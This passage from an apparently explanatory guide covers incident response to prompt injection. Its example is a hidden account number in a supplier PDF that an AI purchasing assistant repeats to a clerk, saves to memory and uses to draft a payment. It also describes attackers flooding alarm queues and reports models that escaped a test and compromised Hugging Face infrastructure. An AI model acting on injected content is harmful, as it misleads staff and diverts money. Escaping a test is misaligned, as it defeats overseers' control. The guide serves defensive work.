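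By the same rule, a response is justified once *p* reaches *C* / (*L* + *C*), which is 0.01 per cent for the hold and 29 per cent for the shutdown. The team will rarely know *p* precisely, but holding the message would be right even if the true probability were 80 times lower than the estimate.

*L* includes only the loss that the response would prevent. Holding a payment change, for example, can't prevent the loss from a wrong account number that a clerk has already read. When one response is already in place, *L* for the next one is only the additional loss it would prevent. Withdrawing the payment tool for an afternoon might cost $200, which passes the test when considered alone. But if the hold has already stopped the only suspicious payment, withdrawing the tool may prevent very little further loss.

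If a reviewer finds hidden text in the file that triggered the alarm, *p* might rise to 60 per cent, and a shutdown would then pass the test, with $30,000 on the left and $8,000 on the right. But if withdrawing the payment tool would prevent the same loss for $200, the company should do that instead.

Severity scores are a poor substitute for this rule. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method that rates an incident from 1 to 4 on five kinds of impact, including finance and availability, and uses the highest rating. This method suits a confirmed incident, but it ignores the probability that an alarm is false. Every alarm about an assistant that can draft large payments might be rated 4.

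### Alarm fatigue and deliberate false alarms

The rule applies to each alarm separately, but reviewers have limited time. Reviewing 1,009 alarms a day at five minutes each takes 84 hours, which is work for ten or eleven people. A smaller team is likely to approve payments carelessly, which may be worse than no review, because colleagues will assume that somebody checked the payment.

The team can group alarms that come from the same file or sender and review the groups with the highest *p* × *L* first. It also needs a rule for held actions that nobody reviews in time. A payment change could lapse after a day, while a routine meeting invitation could go ahead. OWASP suggests attaching possible next steps to each alarm, so the reviewer doesn't have to work them out each time.

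Some attackers may want to cause false alarms. A supplier's competitor could send a company documents in the supplier's name, filled with well-known attack phrases, so that the company quarantines everything from that supplier. Another attacker could flood the review queue until staff loosen the threshold, then send the real attack. The repeated text that made some tasks fail under ActGuard was a mild version of this problem.

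Automatic shutdowns are especially dangerous because an attacker can trigger them repeatedly, while the cost rule assumes only one false alarm. Anyone with the purchasing department's email address could disable its assistant by finding a phrase that triggers a $20,000 shutdown and resending it.

Automatic responses should therefore affect as little as possible. The software can quarantine a suspicious file and limit uploads through the link that delivered it, without penalising the supplier named in the text. OWASP recommends rate limits for each user or account, plus an overall limit in case an attacker spreads requests over many accounts. If alarms suddenly surge, the system should alert a person and never raise the alarm threshold automatically. Staff also need a way to do urgent work by hand while the queue is full.

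### Preserving evidence without losing time

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. This is hard to do while an agent is running, because the agent could make a payment before a large index is copied. Reversible responses avoid this conflict. The team can immediately hold the action and quarantine the file, then make the copies, and only then delete anything.

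The order of steps matters most for memory. The coalition's containment measures for assistants with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. If the team in the purchasing example took these steps first, it would lose the record linking note 31 to the price list.

OWASP also recommends a forensic hold, which suspends the routine deletion of logs. The hold should cover the agent's actions, prompts, memory, tool calls and messages to other agents. For the price list, the team also keeps the original PDF, the upload record and the indexed passages. It stores a hash of each copy and records who has handled it.

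Investigators can then replay the attack by going through the recorded steps in order, without running the model again. If the memory store is append-only, meaning software adds entries but never overwrites them, investigators can apply the recorded writes up to day 16 and see exactly what the assistant's memory contained that morning.

A replay shows what the model read and what it did next, but it can't prove that one passage caused the action. To test that, the team can rerun the task many times in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the passage. If the wrong account number appears in 18 of 20 runs with the passage and in none of 20 without it, the passage is very probably the cause. The report should separate such inferences from recorded facts and mention any gaps in the logs.

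AI tools that investigators use to read the evidence are also at risk from injected content. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

### From the alarm back to the PDF

Suppose software blocks the payment draft on day 20, raises an alarm and quarantines the price list. A reviewer opens the alarm on day 22 and works backwards:

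1. The alarm gives the trace identifier, T-2041, and the blocked account number.
2. The recorded prompt contains that number in passage 7 of the price list.
3. The file's record gives the upload link and the time of arrival on day 0. The number is in the extracted text but not in the image of the page.
4. The reviewer phones the supplier and learns that it hasn't changed banks.
5. The reviewer lists every other file that came through the same link or contains the same account number.

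After the phone call, the reviewer no longer has to rely on probabilities. The company revokes the upload link and warns the supplier that someone else has used it.

### Forward to every answer, note and summary

The reviewer now has to find everything the price list influenced. Software starts with a list of all the file's passages, finds every task whose prompt contained an item on the list, and adds whatever those tasks saved or published to the list. It repeats the search with the new items until it finds nothing more. It searches the prompts because the assistant's citations are unreliable.

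In this example, the quarantine on day 20 came too late to contain the false account number. The assistant had already saved note 31, and on day 21 it loaded the note while writing a monthly supplier summary. The automatic quarantine should have included everything linked to the price list in the log.

| What the search finds | Link to the price list | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on day 9 about delivery times | The prompt contained passage 7 | Confirms that the answer was correct |
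| Answer on day 16 with the wrong account | The prompt contained the hidden text | Calls the clerk and checks for payments or changes made by hand |
| Payment draft on day 20 | The alarm itself | Rejects it |
| Note 31 on day 20 | The same task saved it | Copies it as evidence, then deletes it |
| Supplier summary on day 21 | The prompt contained note 31 | Withdraws it, sends a correction and checks which agents have read it |

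The company contacts the clerk first because money may already be on its way to the attacker. If it is, the company calls its bank before continuing the search.

The trace doesn't include what people did with the answers. The clerk may have pasted the account number into a spreadsheet or email, so the team also searches the company's files for the number. It should repeat this search a week later, in case somebody has uploaded an old spreadsheet to the index.

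The forward search can also include far too many items. If five tasks read each suspect item and each saves one new item, a single suspect item leads to 125 new ones in the third round. Many of these will be harmless, because most of what a model reads often has no effect on its output. The team can first check the items that contain the attacker's number or led to an action, while software labels the rest as untrusted until somebody has checked them.

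After the team removes the false information, it rebuilds the summary from clean sources and reruns the probe questions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases with closer monitoring. The assistant could answer questions for a few days before it regains the payment tool.

### When the response playbook takes over

A team working on a suspicion needs to know when to hand the case to the company's incident responders. OWASP advises defining incident criteria before an agent goes into use, and its examples include unauthorised tool use and contamination spreading between agents. For injected content, a company could start its response playbook when any of these is true:

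- Somebody has acted on the false information, or money or private data has left the company.
- The content has spread to another system, or the attacker has a working credential.
- The team needs a response that it has no authority to order, such as stopping the system.
- The team can't confirm or dismiss a serious suspicion within one working day.

The last condition prevents a case from staying in the queue because nobody is sure about it. In the purchasing example, the team should hand the case over by day 22, because the attacker has used an upload link and a clerk has received the wrong account number. If the first check had caught the file on day 0, the team could have revoked the link, recorded a minor incident and closed it.

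The responders should receive the trace, the preserved copies, and the list of affected answers and people. They also need to know which protective measures are in force and when each one expires. Otherwise, a held payment could go through overnight because each team thought the other was watching it.

### When reporting duties begin

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A provider is broadly a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The article takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

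The European Union's July 2026 amendment did not change that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty seems to have no practical effect before those dates. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also concludes that reporting for high-risk systems has not yet begun. Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly.

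The purchasing assistant probably won't be high-risk at all. A recruiter's screening system probably will be, so the job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is a more relevant example. Even then, the provider has to report only a serious incident, which means one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
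- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the third of these narrowly, as significant interference with people's rights on a large scale. One applicant cheating would probably not qualify, but planted content that made the system reject candidates because of their ethnicity could.

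A suspicion of injected content doesn't create a duty to report by itself. But once serious harm has occurred, the provider must report it as soon as it establishes a causal link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries). The first report can be incomplete.

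Article 73 also requires a provider, after reporting, to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause. The draft guidance gives modified logs and overwritten training data as examples. Resetting an agent's memory could plausibly count too, which is another reason to quarantine and copy before deleting.

A company that only uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls a deployer, must tell the provider first and then the authorities. According to Hennis, this duty starts in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

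The amendment didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Those rules already require providers of the models with the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI informed the office after its models escaped a test in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

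Manufacturers of digital products, including software makers, have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If injected content exposes personal data or disrupts a bank or an essential service, data protection or sector rules may set their own deadlines. The company's lawyers should work out which rules apply to each AI system before an incident occurs.

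### Drills with marked test documents

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, practical drills that measure response times, and simulated prompt injections that test detection. A company can combine the last two by planting harmless test documents in its own system.

For the purchasing assistant, each document could describe a fictitious supplier and give an account number that the payment system always rejects. Some documents contain a hidden command and others only a false statement. Each has a unique marker, such as an unusual product code, so the team can find every copy afterwards. The documents arrive through the same upload links and mailboxes as real ones. Real buyers won't ask about a supplier that doesn't exist, so the team uses a test account to ask about it.

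The drill's organisers keep a sealed list of the markers and a removal date for each document. The detectors must not have access to this list, or the drill will measure how well they recognise the markers. Reviewers shouldn't know which alarms belong to the drill, and should treat each one as real until an organiser tells them otherwise.

Suppose the company plants 40 documents and runs the drill for 21 days:

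| Checkpoint | Documents that reached it | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ingestion point | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Prompt boundary | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Output boundary | 9 | 5 | 56% |

Of the 18 documents that passed the first check, three never appeared in a prompt and four passed every later check, so the system caught 33 of the 40. The percentages for the later checks are rough because few documents reached them. The check at the prompt boundary caught 6 of 15, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent. To test the later checks properly, the company can put a second batch directly into an isolated copy of the index.

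The median detection delay in this drill is a few minutes, because the first check caught more than half of the documents as they arrived, but seven documents raised no alarm in three weeks. The team should report that number next to the median and count those delays as "more than 21 days". Meghnagi and colleagues suggest giving the board the mean detection time, but a mean can't include documents the system never caught, and leaving them out would hide the worst failures.

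The third measure is the number of exposures before the alarm, counting both prompts that contained the document and answers that repeated its false claim. If the payment draft on day 20 triggers the first alarm about the original price list, two earlier prompts had contained the list's text and one clerk had received a false answer. A document that sits unread for 20 days has a longer detection delay than one that misleads 40 people in an afternoon, but it does less harm.

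The drill can also test the response. The team times how long it takes to withdraw the payment tool and to restore it. Then it traces each test document forward and compares the results with a search for the marker and the fictitious supplier's name. If tracing finds 12 copies and the search finds three more, the log is missing some links, and the team can look for the step that failed to record them.
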